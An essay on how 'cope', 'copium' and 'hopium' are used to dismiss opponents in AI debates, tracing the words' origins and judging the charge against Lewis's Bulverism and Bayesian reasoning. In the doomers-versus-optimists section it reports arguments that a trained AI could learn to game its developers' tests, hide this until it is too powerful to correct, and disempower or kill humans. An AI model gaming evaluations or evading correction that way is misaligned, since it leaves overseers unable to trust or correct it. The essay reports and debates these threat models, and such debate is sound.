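# "Cope" and "copium" as dismissals in AI debates

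## What the words mean and where they came from

"Cope", "copium" and "hopium" are slang for comforting beliefs. They appear mostly online, in discussions of sport, elections and investments. People arguing about artificial intelligence also use them, usually to dismiss a view without answering it.

The noun "cope" means a belief or argument that supposedly spares its holder a painful truth. "Copium" combines "cope" and "opium" to name an imaginary drug for someone who will not accept a loss. "Hopium" is the same joke about unfounded hope for the future. "Cope and seethe" is a taunt that tells someone to go away and be upset. Grammarphobia's *Are ‘hopium’ and ‘copium’ nope-iums?* (2026), a column on a language blog, reports that Collins has entries for both "copium" and "hopium", that Merriam-Webster has one only for "copium", and that both publishers label the words slang.

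An invented exchange shows how people use these words. Ana, a translator, writes on a forum that AI will never handle novels well because it has no ear for a sentence. Ben replies that this is cope. A year earlier, Ana had predicted that no program would beat a professional in a blind test. One has just done so, and when she says the judges were careless, Ben answers "copium". Carl adds that governments will surely agree on sensible rules before anyone gets hurt, and Ben tells him to put down the hopium. Ben's replies don't show whether Ana is right about novels, and when she points out that he hasn't addressed anything she wrote, he tells her to cope and seethe.

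Ben keeps making the cope charge, which means he claims that an opponent's view is self-soothing instead of answering it. People in several loose camps make this charge and receive it. A capability sceptic doubts that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what others say they can. A doomer thinks that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Opponents often apply the label, though some people adopt it themselves. An optimist expects advanced AI to go well, or its dangers to be manageable. An accelerationist wants faster AI development, often under the banner "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The camps overlap, and many accelerationists are also optimists.

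### The noun "cope"

The verb "cope" is old, and psychologists use it in a technical sense that carries no scorn. *Hope, Cope or Rope?* (Laplante and Boislard, 2026) takes its definition from a 1984 theory by Lazarus and Folkman, in which coping is any effort, in thought or action, to manage demands that seem to exceed a person's resources. Coping can address the problem or the feelings it causes. Someone who takes a second job to pay off a debt is coping in this sense, without any self-deception.

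The slang noun is narrower and is commonly said to come from incel forums. Incels ("involuntary celibates") are men in a misogynistic online subculture who blame women and society for their lack of sexual relationships. According to Laplante and Boislard, incels use "cope" for things a man does to feel better temporarily, such as lifting weights or playing video games, while still believing that his situation cannot change. They use "hope" for efforts to change the situation and "rope" for suicide. The two researchers coded 3,234 comments from three forums, and the "cope" category consisted of venting (472 instances) and avoidance (242).

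This usage rests on what incels call the black pill, the doctrine that men without certain physical features have no chance with women, whatever they do. Someone who accepts it will judge any encouraging thought to be a cope without looking into the particular case. According to earlier research cited by Laplante and Boislard, some incels treat hope itself as a failure to accept the black pill. So people who use the word in this setting already assume that the thought they are dismissing is false.

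There is good evidence that the forums used the word heavily. *The incel lexicon* (Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2021) compared about 3.5 million comments from three incel forums on Reddit with some 2 million random Reddit comments. "Cope" was the 192nd most frequent word in the incel comments, a little ahead of "personality", and about the 7,078th in the random ones. The count combines the noun with the ordinary verb, but the phrases most typical of the incel comments include "is a cope", "massive cope" and "the biggest cope", so the noun probably accounts for much of the gap. The word's frequency stayed steady as Reddit banned one forum after another and the users regrouped.

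Whether incels coined the noun is harder to say. Know Your Meme's *Cope / Seethe*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, gives as the origin a definition that a user added to Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its readers, on August 9, 2019. A person who copes in this sense "rejects a harsh truth, and adopts a less disturbing belief instead", and the user named incels as frequent users of the term. (The definition also makes a cope a belief, where Laplante and Boislard mostly describe activities. The belief is what matters in arguments about AI.)

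The noun was in use almost three years before the Urban Dictionary entry. Garson O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found it in a tweet of October 10, 2016 about college football. The tweet's writer wondered whether the story that Florida was scared of playing LSU was "just a cope for rival fans". The tweet doesn't explain the word or allude to incel forums.

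This doesn't refute the incel story either. Gothard and colleagues begin their month-by-month comparisons in the summer of 2016, only a few months before the tweet, and give no date for the first "a cope" in their data. The noun could have spread from the forums to football fans by that October, or the other way. It could also have arisen more than once, since English speakers often turn verbs into nouns ("a fail", "a big ask"). O'Toole also found a 2014 tweet with the phrase "cope out", perhaps a variant of "cop out".

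Frequency of use can't settle whether incels coined the noun, because a community may use a word constantly without having invented it. Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, guarded against a related mistake by leaving out words that are common elsewhere online, even ones incels use a lot, such as "redpilled", which comes from the film *The Matrix*. Wiktionary's volunteers also seem to have grown more cautious. An older version of their entry for *cope* labels the noun "incel slang", while the version that O'Toole quotes in July 2026 has only "slang". The safest reading is that incel forums took up the noun early and probably made it more contemptuous, but that nobody has shown they coined it.

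The noun has since spread beyond both settings. According to Wiktionary's entry for *cope cage*, by 2022 people were mocking the improvised metal frames on Russian tanks as "cope cages" because the frames seemed useless against Ukraine's anti-tank missiles.

### Copium

The history of "copium" usually starts with an album of that name by the Oakland rapper Keak da Sneak. Know Your Meme's *Copium* lists it as the earliest known use, in June 2003. The album may be unrelated to the slang. Its title stood for "Counting Other People's Money", according to Zimmer, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*. O'Toole (2024), in *Blend*, thinks a link to opium is possible but found nobody at the time who explained the title as "cope" plus "opium". He found a fan on a hip-hop newsgroup who could explain the C, the O and the P but not the "ium".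 O'Toole also found an English band called Copium in newspapers from June 1994, again with no explanation of the name.

His first solid example of the modern sense is an August 2014 tweet that calls copium the best drug for coping mechanisms. Merriam-Webster's entry for *copium* dates the first known use to 2000 but gives no example from that year. According to Grammarphobia, Merriam-Webster's editors say elsewhere that various people probably coined the word independently in the 2000s, which seems right for such an easy pun.

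A user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted "copium" in March 2018, but the word became widely known through a picture. On July 5, 2019, another user posted an image on the site's politics board of Pepe the Frog breathing from a tank labeled "copium." On 4chan, people used the picture to answer sore losers. Chatham House's *The evolution of the Pepe the Frog meme* (2023) recounts that the artist Matt Furie drew Pepe in 2005 as a laid-back comic-book character, and that the Anti-Defamation League added the meme to its database of hate symbols in 2016, after the far right had made racist and antisemitic versions.

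In 2020 left-wing users took up the picture against the right in American electoral politics. On September 24 Donald Trump said that he had hardly heard the people booing him at the Supreme Court, and the left-wing YouTuber Vaush posted the frog as a portrait of him. About a week later another user gave the frog a "Make America Great Again" hat. Both pictures were circulating weeks before the election on November 3, but Know Your Meme's *What Does 'Copium' Mean, And Why Is Everyone Saying 'Cope' Online?* (2022) connects Vaush's tweet with Trump's refusal to concede, and Zimmer and colleagues connect the hat with supporters who were fighting the result.

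Use of the words jumped after Trump lost the 2020 election. A Twitter account that collected Republican reactions to the loss gained over 205,000 followers in four months. People of every political leaning then took up "cope" and "copium" against their opponents, and in January 2022 "copium" was a runner-up in the American Dialect Society's vote for the most creative word of 2021. "Cope and seethe" spread over the same years and grew longer. Know Your Meme's *Cope, Seethe, Mald* traces the three-verb version ("mald" blends "mad" and "balding") to a June 2020 tweet whose author also wrote "im right and I win and you lose".

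On Twitch, a live-video site where viewers chat alongside the stream, the joke is gentler. In March 2021 a user made "Copege", a small animated picture for the chat that shows a crying Pepe with a mask and tank. The popular streamer xQc added it to his channel that May, and by mid-2022 it had reached more than 1,300 channels, as Know Your Meme's *Copege* (2022) reports. Viewers post it when a gamble fails or luck turns bad. Zimmer and colleagues note that people also describe themselves as "on copium", knowing that they are ignoring the odds because they want a certain outcome.

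### Hopium

"Hopium" is much older. The earliest example in Word Histories' *‘hopium’* (2026) is from a London humour magazine of 1864, which called "hope-ium" the best drug in the pharmacopoeia. In December 1873, a few months after a financial panic, a newspaper in Yonkers, New York, asked who did not deal in "hope-ium" in such hard times. The pun then seems to have been little used for a century. The scholar David Chidester used it in a 1988 book on the Jonestown mass deaths, when describing Jim Jones's contempt for conventional religion. It became common from 2008, when critics of Barack Obama turned it against his "Hope" posters.

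Investors gave "hopium" the sense closest to its use about AI. In December 2010 a writer for the financial blog Zero Hedge, under the pen name Tyler Durden, dismissed a Goldman Sachs economic outlook as "hopium". Know Your Meme's *Hopium* lists this among the word's earliest uses on the web, and describes how market commentators came to apply it to people who hold on to failing investments out of false hope. Bitcoin investors took it up later, and a meme titled "Hopium" drew over 2,000 upvotes on Reddit in April 2020. Memes also showed Pepe with a hopium tank. An investor on hopium has made a forecast, and the price will eventually show whether it was right, but someone who calls it hopium today is also making a forecast.

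### Three claims in "that's cope"

When Ben tells Ana "that's cope", he makes three claims at once:

1. Her belief is false.
2. She holds it because it comforts her.
3. It therefore needs no answer.

Popular definitions tend to combine the claim that a belief is false with the claim that it is comforting. A writer at The Daily Dot defines cope as what you do "when you're wrong and you've lost" and will not accept it, so by that definition a cope cannot be true. The dismissal is clearest when the word is used alone. Legost.in's *cope*, an online dictionary entry, lists one sense of the interjection as a contemptuous dismissal, which implies that "the speaker will not engage any further".

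Actual usage is looser than this. Merriam-Webster illustrates "copium" with a sentence by the journalist Sarah O'Connor, who suggests that people do best to stop believing that mental decline is inevitable as they age: "Even if it is copium, it might just work." She concedes that this view is comforting but leaves open whether it is false.

In Ana's case too, some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose her income depends on human translators staying better than machines, and she would be miserable if she thought otherwise. Ben may well be right that her belief comforts her, but she may still be right about novels. Or suppose she last tried a translation program in 2019 and was unimpressed. She could then be badly wrong simply because her information is out of date. Even if she is wrong and is comforting herself, other people on the forum may find her argument persuasive,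 and a reply would be useful to them. C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to arguing straight from a person's motive to their error.

Each claim also needs its own kind of support. Ben would need evidence about translations to show that Ana's belief is false, and evidence about Ana to show that she holds it for comfort, such as signs that she dismisses bad news about her trade and accepts good news without checking it. Whether he owes her a reply is a question about how people ought to argue, which facts about machines or motives can't settle alone.

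Where the charge of "cope" was first used, the belief it targeted was often already known to be false. When a fan explained away a defeat, everyone could see the score, and after the November 2020 election there was a vote count. Some disputes about AI can be checked in the same way, such as whether a program has passed a test, and Ana's prediction about the blind test did turn out to be wrong. But "never" is a forecast, and so is Carl's faith in governments. Ben calls both comforting delusions before anyone can know whether they are wrong.

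## Who uses the charge in AI debates, and against whom

In the clearest written examples, the charge of "cope" is aimed at people who doubt AI's capabilities, and doomers also use it against optimists. Examples of the slang aimed at doomers are hard to find, but their opponents often question their motives in other words. People who use "cope" in an essay or a long conversation usually give reasons as well.

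### Against capability sceptics

Noah Carl (2025), in *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, an essay of January 26 in the online magazine Aporia, complains of "an immense amount of cope about AI, especially from conservatives". He means both people who say that AI is unimpressive and can't do much, and people who grant that it can do a lot but expect its effects on society to be largely or wholly good. These beliefs don't fit together well, and people who hold the second are optimists, but either belief would let a reader avoid the conclusion in Carl's title.

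Against the claim that AI is unimpressive, Carl lists experiments:

- Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human or an AI. The participants took the best AI for a human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time and an obsolete program 22% of the time.
- Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to an online psychology exam at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them and gave them better grades than they gave students.
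- John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered in public online, and put them to an AI. Other physicians, who didn't know which answer was which, preferred the AI's in 79% of cases.
- Karan Girotra and colleagues pooled 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from an AI. Of the 40 that judges rated best, the AI had produced 35.

He adds that an AI had recently solved 25% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only a month before, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years.

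This is good evidence against anyone who says that AI can't do much. But most of it concerns short tasks with a clear end, so it is weaker against a sceptic who doubts that AI can run a long project unsupervised. It is also all about machines, so it doesn't show why sceptics hold their views. Carl uses "cope" to mean defending a position one should have abandoned, and someone can do that out of habit, or because they haven't read the studies, without getting any comfort from it.

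The political writer Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, makes a similar charge against journalists. He describes three kinds of "AI denialism" in the press. Some articles portray AI as incompetent. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Still others say its economic impact is overstated. He concludes that attempts to pretend that no revolution is under way "are little more than cope".

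Mounk argues with each view before he uses the word. He admits that chatbots invent quotations when he asks them to find one he half remembers. But he thinks dismissing them for that is like the old joke about a man who watches an acrobat ride a unicycle along a high wire while juggling torches and playing the violin, and complains that he is no Paganini. He also accepts that language models work by predicting the next word, but argues that if they do in moments what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change regardless of how they do it. He expects the missing economic gains to come slowly because firms and regulators have to reorganize first. In medicine, for example, he thinks AI already matches the best doctors at many diagnostic tasks, but that strict rules and doctors' interest in keeping their work have held it back.

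Mounk offers less evidence that denialists are comforting themselves. His main example of a denialist is Jia Tolentino, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that AI is "frankly gross to me" and that she had never used ChatGPT. Disgust and lack of experience could explain her view without any need for comfort. Mounk's best evidence of avoidance is his own behavior. He is convinced that AI is underhyped, yet he finds it hard to act on that belief, and most of what his own magazine publishes doesn't touch on AI.

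Two of Mounk's readers defended the sceptics. One, a programmer who works in AI, stood by the term "stochastic parrot". This reader wrote that people learn little by rote beyond the alphabet and the times table, and that the idea that brains work like today's AI is part of the hype. The other said that language models have no lasting picture of the outside world to check their words against. This reader also thought the business hopeless, because companies were investing trillions to earn billions and, unlike ordinary software firms, had to pay heavily for each expansion. Both readers argued on the merits, whether or not they were right, but the second also blamed "hype grifters", and so attributed the other side's error to its motives too.

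"Denialist" is used to dismiss critics in much the same way as "cope", and the lawyer Richard Stevens objects to it in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, January 2026). He is answering Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of the company Unanimous AI, who had written that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Stevens replies that this confuses denialism, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, with denial, a common human reaction to something frightening. Someone who said that AI systems never improve would be a denialist, but in his view most critics are pointing to real problems. He says that calling them denialists "poisons the well" by turning readers against them before anyone has looked at their arguments.

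The objection fits Rosenberg better than Mounk. According to Stevens, Rosenberg names nobody who holds the views he attacks, whereas Mounk sets out each view and argues against it. Someone could also make the charge against Stevens. Mind Matters belongs to a center at the Discovery Institute that champions "human exceptionalism", so he too may have something to protect. But that wouldn't make his distinction between denialism and denial any less sound.

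People who worry about AI's dangers also make the charge against each other. When Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was a leading model, some complained that even the AI safety community was refusing to see how capable such systems had become, because humans can't bear to lose their place at the top. Others replied that they had seen leading models fail visual tasks any child could do and write bad code unless an expert watched closely. They could also find the same models frightening and impressive, and they thought it odd to accuse a community of denial when its members commonly discuss human extinction in the 2030s.

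### Doomers against optimists

Doomers apply the slang to the hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave humanity alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) answers an argument he considers standard among accelerationists in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a series of Twitter posts from that September. The argument is that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. If that were true, people would be safe even if nobody managed to make AI care about them.

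Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI decades before most people had heard of the problem, replies that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If the machines surrounded the Sun with a shell to collect its energy, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can spare it. He might spend it on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

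Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight by trading. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker side produces enough to cover its upkeep. When cars arrived, feeding horses wasn't always profitable, and some were sent to glue factories. He uses the phrase "complicated hopium" to dismiss the more elaborate arguments that uncaring superintelligences would spare Earth.

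Readers on the forum LessWrong, where a user reposted the thread, were divided. One asked for less of this sort of thing, and another pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity. (A commenter put the total at around $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth.) The most serious complaint was that Yudkowsky had skipped the best opposing argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that superintelligences might care about people a little, which could be enough if sparing Earth takes as few resources as Yudkowsky calculates.

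Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had set out to refute one bad argument and had done so. That seems right as far as it goes. His "hopium" remark is about machines that don't care about humans at all, so it doesn't apply to Christiano's argument, though a hurried reader could easily think it applies to every hopeful argument. Some commenters also disputed Christiano's idea directly. One wrote that an AI that would pay a dollar to keep you alive still wouldn't pay for the artificial habitat you would need once it had taken the Earth apart.

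Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom by 2050 at 50%, dismisses a related hope as "cope" in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast conversation. His interviewer, Peter Clarke, said that humanity is bound to destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons, so its only way through may be to build a "benevolent god", however slim the chance. Clarke also suggested that creatures care more about life as they become more intelligent. Shapira connected this with Mike Israetel's belief that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out why morality is useful, and with Elon Musk's expectation that a curious AI will keep humans because they are interesting. Israetel is a fitness personality. "That's all a bunch of cope as far as I can tell," Shapira said.

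He then asked Clarke to imagine an AI selected only for how well it reproduces, like a virus. It uses logic to build factories that make more of itself. Shapira doesn't see how the same logic would lead it to value people. It wouldn't need to trade with them, because it could make better things itself. If it wanted to learn from them, it could study a few and then kill them.

This example depends heavily on its starting point, an AI selected only for reproduction and therefore without concern for humans. Shapira had argued for that starting point earlier in the conversation. Developers train an AI by rewarding answers they like, and he expects such a system to learn to score well on their tests rather than to care about the developers. The difference would show only once the AI had become too powerful to correct.

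Clarke responded to the word "cope" by retreating to uncertainty. He said people picture a superintelligence by analogy with gods from Bronze Age stories, and "we just fundamentally have no idea" what it would be like. Shapira disagreed. As a teenager he had assumed that nobody could know whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, then learned that Euclid had proved it. He thinks people can also reason about what any very capable goal-seeking system would do. The comparison is generous to his side, since his forecast, to which he gives even odds, is not a proof like Euclid's.

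Clarke's benevolent god is also easy to attack, because he introduced it as humanity's only way out. Other optimists start from how today's models behave. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, another forum post, concedes that casual optimists argue badly, since pointing out that Claude is nice doesn't answer the worry that much longer training could produce a system with its own goals. The writer is still struck by how capable current models are and how far they can be trusted, but admits that most of this trust comes from what the models can't yet do, such as seize power. Shapira agrees that today's systems are almost always helpful, but expects that to change abruptly once AI becomes better than humans at getting the outcomes it aims for.

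### Optimists and accelerationists against doomers

We found no well-documented case of an optimist or accelerationist dismissing a doomer's view as "cope" or "copium". Some probably exist on X, where the slang is common and old posts are hard to search. The word also fits doomers less easily, since the belief that AI may kill everyone isn't obviously comforting.

Accelerationists more often accuse doomers of profiting from fear or spreading it than of coping. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* gives two examples. After the blogger Aella advertised PLZDONTKILLUS, a free month-long residency for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI, the investor Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of doomers "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" and said that the young people around it believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. Guillaume Verdon, the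 physicist who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, accused doomers of psychological warfare that would cause "mass anxiety". Both men make claims about motives, but neither says that doom comforts anyone, and Verdon's claim that doomers would cause anxiety is almost the opposite.

The same kind of attack was familiar by December 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, complained that e/acc's supporters continually attacked their opponents personally and described them as cult members. The writer Mike Solana, for example, had said that effective altruism, a charitable movement with many members who worry about AI, increasingly looked like a cult. One commenter thought Mowshowitz himself had shown too little curiosity, and quoted Verdon's manifesto at length to show what Verdon believes. Another said the personal attacks had made both sides too irritated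 to discuss anything.

Shapira has faced a milder version of the charge. A former software developer who calls himself Asian Dad Energy said in a video that "scammers and grifters" package AI doom as a product, "capitalizing on anxiety for profit". When the developer later came on the show, Shapira asked him, "Are you calling me a scammer?"

Some of the doomers' critics leave motives aside and argue about what should count as evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with critics who say the company's work will destroy the world, but can't find a standard argument to respond to. Their title accuses the doomers of telling stories that no evidence could refute. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated opponents who would accept only one kind of evidence.

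A few writers suggest that believing in doom can be comforting, though they don't use the slang. Clarke, who says he would pick the accelerationists over the doomers every time, writes of "a sense of safety in the status quo that AI doomers cling to". In his account, the comfort comes from the doomers' remedy, which is to slow down and keep the world as it is. In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, Johnson (2026), who shows no sign of being an accelerationist, compares doomers to religious prophets who foretell destruction and also promise salvation, and finds a faith in technology beneath their fear of it.

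The gentlest version of the charge comes from doomers' own circles. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, suggests that some people may dwell on doom because they are in pain and want someone to notice and respond. The writer isn't sure whether this is happening on LessWrong, and adds that people with this need can still point to real problems.

Doomers usually answer that they would love to be wrong. The forum user Violet Hour has heard this often ("it would be a huge relief if I'm wrong!") and thinks it combines two different wishes. Someone who predicts a catastrophe would surely be glad if it didn't happen, provided the prediction had been reasonable when they made it. They might not be glad to learn that it had been unreasonable all along. Shapira, for example, told Clarke that he has known the arguments for doom since college and has spent the last few years watching other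 people catch up with them. He could be delighted to survive and still not enjoy learning that those arguments were bad.

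## Is the charge a fallacy, or sometimes fair?

The cope charge is a fallacy when someone uses it in place of a refutation. It can be fair once someone has given a refutation, or when the person accused of coping wants others to take her word for something. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made most of the case against this kind of charge long before the slang existed.

### Bulverism

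Lewis called the mistake "Bulverism". A short version of his essay appeared in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941, according to a reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, a post on the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia. Lewis read a longer version to the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society, in February 1944, and the club's journal printed it that June.

Freudians traced people's opinions to their complexes, and Marxists traced them to economic class. Lewis asked whether these hidden causes taint all thoughts or only some, and whether a tainted thought must be untrue. If all thoughts are tainted, so are Freud's and Marx's. If a tainted thought can still be true, the opinions that Freudians and Marxists criticize may be true as well. If only some thoughts are tainted, the Freudian needs a way to find out which.

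Lewis argued that you can't identify mistaken beliefs by picking out the ones that match the thinker's wishes, because some of the things people would like to believe are bound to be true. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank, and you suspect him of wishful thinking. You can find out only by doing the sum yourself, not by studying his state of mind. His psychology doesn't matter if his arithmetic is right. Once you have found a mistake, you might go on to ask why he is so bad at arithmetic.

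The name comes from Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy of five who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realizes that he will never need to refute anybody. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. (The father is right about every triangle, and would be right if he were a woman.)

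Bulverism combines three faults. It is circular, because Bulver assumes his opponent is wrong and then treats his explanation of the error as proof of it. He also commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim only by where it came from, and he argues ad hominem, attacking the person instead of the argument. When Ben tells Ana "that's cope", he assumes her belief is false and so skips the question of whether AI can translate novels.

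### A motive for every view

Lewis thought anyone could use Bulverism. Critics dismissed his religion by saying that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world. He could reply that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that no eternal punishment awaits them. Lewis was willing to grant both motives, but neither had any bearing on whether Christianity was true. He saw capitalists and communists dismissing each other in the same way, and warned that when both sides do this, "between the two reason itself is discredited".

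It is easy to commit Bulverism by accident. The first commenter on the A Pilgrim in Narnia post said he had heard a lot of it lately from people who insisted on calling a certain mass murderer a terrorist. He then did the same thing himself, saying that the man wasn't a terrorist but that they desperately wanted him to be.

Anyone can invent a comforting motive for any view about AI:

- A capability sceptic gets to keep her trade, and her feeling that human work is special.
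- An optimist doesn't have to be afraid for his children.
- An accelerationist with a job at an AI company can think of his salary as a service to humanity.
- A doomer can stop saving for old age, blame the coming catastrophe for an unfinished degree, and feel like one of the few people who understand.
- Someone who says that nobody can know gets out of having to decide anything.

Anyone can invent these motives without knowing the person, and can just as easily invent motives for the opposite belief. The sceptic may be ill and badly want AI to find a cure. The doomer may lose sleep over AI and wish he had never heard of it. Someone making the cope charge mentions only the motive that suits it.

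*Comparative Bias*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, complains about this habit. The writer imagines a member of LessWrong thinking about "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, and lists biases that would make it seem a large concern alongside others that would make it seem a small one. Listing the biases on only one side is little use, because nobody can tell which way this person is likely to err without some idea of how strong both sets are. The writer also suspects that people generally assume others are biased against their own view rather than towards it.

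Knowing more psychology may make this worse. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself too, not just to people she disagreed with. She replied, "Are you kidding? This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

Yudkowsky once told a man that clever people can use their intelligence to defend whatever they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of doing this, without pointing to a flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky calls such a reply a "Fully General Counterargument", because it can be used against any conclusion, true or false. He also cites research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people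 were more prone to one-sided reasoning, because they had more knowledge to use in arguing against facts they didn't like.

When LessWrong reran the post, a reader said he could easily think of biases to accuse an opponent of, and that the accusations would probably hurt the opponent's standing with an audience even if untrue. He struggled to see how he could misuse his knowledge of mathematics that way. "Copium" is even easier to misuse, since Ben doesn't have to learn the name of a bias.

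### Carl's defence of the word

Noah Carl, who complained that there was so much cope about AI, didn't always like the word. When it began to catch on, he thought it meant only defending a position that someone else disagreed with. One person would explain why he believed something, and another would reply that this was cope. Carl later changed his mind, and in his essay he uses the word to mean defending a position that "you really should have abandoned".

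Carl's definition presupposes a refutation, because nobody "should have abandoned" a position without good enough reason. Anyone who uses the word this way ought to be able to produce that refutation. The definition doesn't include comfort, so Carl doesn't have to prove anything about his opponents' feelings, though a reader who knows the word from elsewhere will probably assume that he is talking about them.

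His old complaint still partly applies, however. People who disagree with you often think you should have abandoned your position by now, so in practice they can use the word in Carl's sense as freely as they used it before. The difference between the two meanings matters only when someone asks them to justify the "should".

Lewis had no objection to looking for the psychological causes of an error once someone had shown that it was an error, so he would have accepted a charge of "cope" made at that point. Knowing the cause can help identify what else to check. If Lewis's sum came out wrong because he wanted to be rich, his estimate of what his house is worth probably needs checking too, but it probably doesn't if he just misread a smudged figure.

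The same goes for someone who keeps finding new excuses. Ana has already blamed careless judges for the result of one blind test. Suppose a second test, with better judges, goes the same way and she blames the choice of text, then after a third she blames the choice of language. People on the forum may reasonably begin to suspect that no result would change her mind, and "cope" is a rude but recognizable name for what she is doing. Even so, any of her excuses could be correct. The judges may have been careless, and someone has to check before Ben can count that excuse against her.

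### When a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

The bank balance suits Lewis's argument unusually well, because anyone with the accounts can redo the sum. If the accounts were locked away and you had only the account holder's word, it would matter whether he tends to imagine that he is rich. Similarly, a jury that learns of a witness's conviction for perjury can't conclude that she is lying this time, but it can reasonably rely on her less.

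Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) explains why. In its example, two boxes, A and B, are for sale, and one contains a diamond. Some signs help indicate which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and omits every sign that favours A.

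The arguer's bottom line depends only on who paid more. It would have been the same wherever the diamond was, and nothing the arguer writes above it can change that. Someone who was curious would first list all the signs for both boxes and then write down a conclusion, such as an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B. Her conclusion has some value as evidence because different signs would have led her to a different one.

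People can argue for a conclusion because they wish it were true, just as they can because a box owner hired them to. Yudkowsky describes a driver whose brakes squeal and who doesn't want to pay for new ones, so he looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. The reasons may sound good, but he reached his conclusion by following a rule of never repairing anything expensive. If Ana's wish to keep her income settled her view of AI in the same way, then Ben can learn nothing about AI from the fact that she holds it.

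Yudkowsky meant this as advice for examining one's own thinking and warned readers not to use it against any conclusion they dislike, since calling an opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument. He adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the Sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. The blue stamp is also still a real sign even if the person who mentions it was hired to do so, but you haven't heard about box A.

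Ben would also have to show that comfort settled Ana's view, and finding a cause for the view isn't enough. The philosopher Roger White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with his belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory is both part of the cause of his belief and a good reason for it. So "you believe that because you remember the name" explains where the belief came from without casting doubt on it.

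This complicates Lewis's distinction between reasons and ordinary causes. He describes the Bulverist as trying to show that other people have only causes for their beliefs while he himself has reasons. White's memory is both a cause and a reason. Ana's twenty years as a translator could be both too, since they gave her a stake in the answer and also taught her what goes wrong in a translated novel. When Ben tells her "you just believe that because it's your job", the important word is "just". To justify it, he needs to show that what she learned from that work plays no part in her belief, or at least that her wishes have made her judge the evidence less carefully than she normally would.

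### An expert's endorsement in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the charge can matter when it is true. A company has a plan for controlling a powerful AI, and you can't test the plan. You think it is as likely to work as to fail, so the odds are 1:1. Then it is endorsed by an expert who you know endorses 90% of plans that work and 30% of plans that fail.

Suppose 100 of 200 plans like this one work, and she endorses 90 of the working plans and 30 of the failing ones. Of the 120 plans she endorses, 90 work, so her endorsement raises the probability that a plan works from 50% to 75%. She is three times as likely to endorse a working plan as a failing one, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1.

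Now suppose she finds the thought of failure so unbearable that, for comfort, she would endorse 90% of the plans that work and 90% of those that don't. She endorses 180 of the 200 plans, and 90 of those work, which is 50%. Her endorsement doesn't change your estimate, which started at 50%. The probability doesn't fall to zero, because a plan doesn't get worse when someone takes comfort in it. If you had started at 80% for other reasons, you would still be at 80%.

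Her endorsement would count against the plan only if she endorsed failing plans more often than working ones. If she endorsed 30% of the working plans and 90% of the failing ones, the probability that the plan works would drop to 25%. But someone who just wants good news has no reason to prefer plans that fail.

Usually you would only suspect that comfort is involved. Suppose you think there is an even chance that it decides her verdicts, and that otherwise she judges as she did at first. You should then expect her to endorse about 60% of failing plans, halfway between 30% and 90%. Of every 150 plans she endorses, 90 would work, so a plan she endorses has a 60% chance of working. A plausible but unproven cope charge therefore makes her endorsement weaker evidence without making it worthless.

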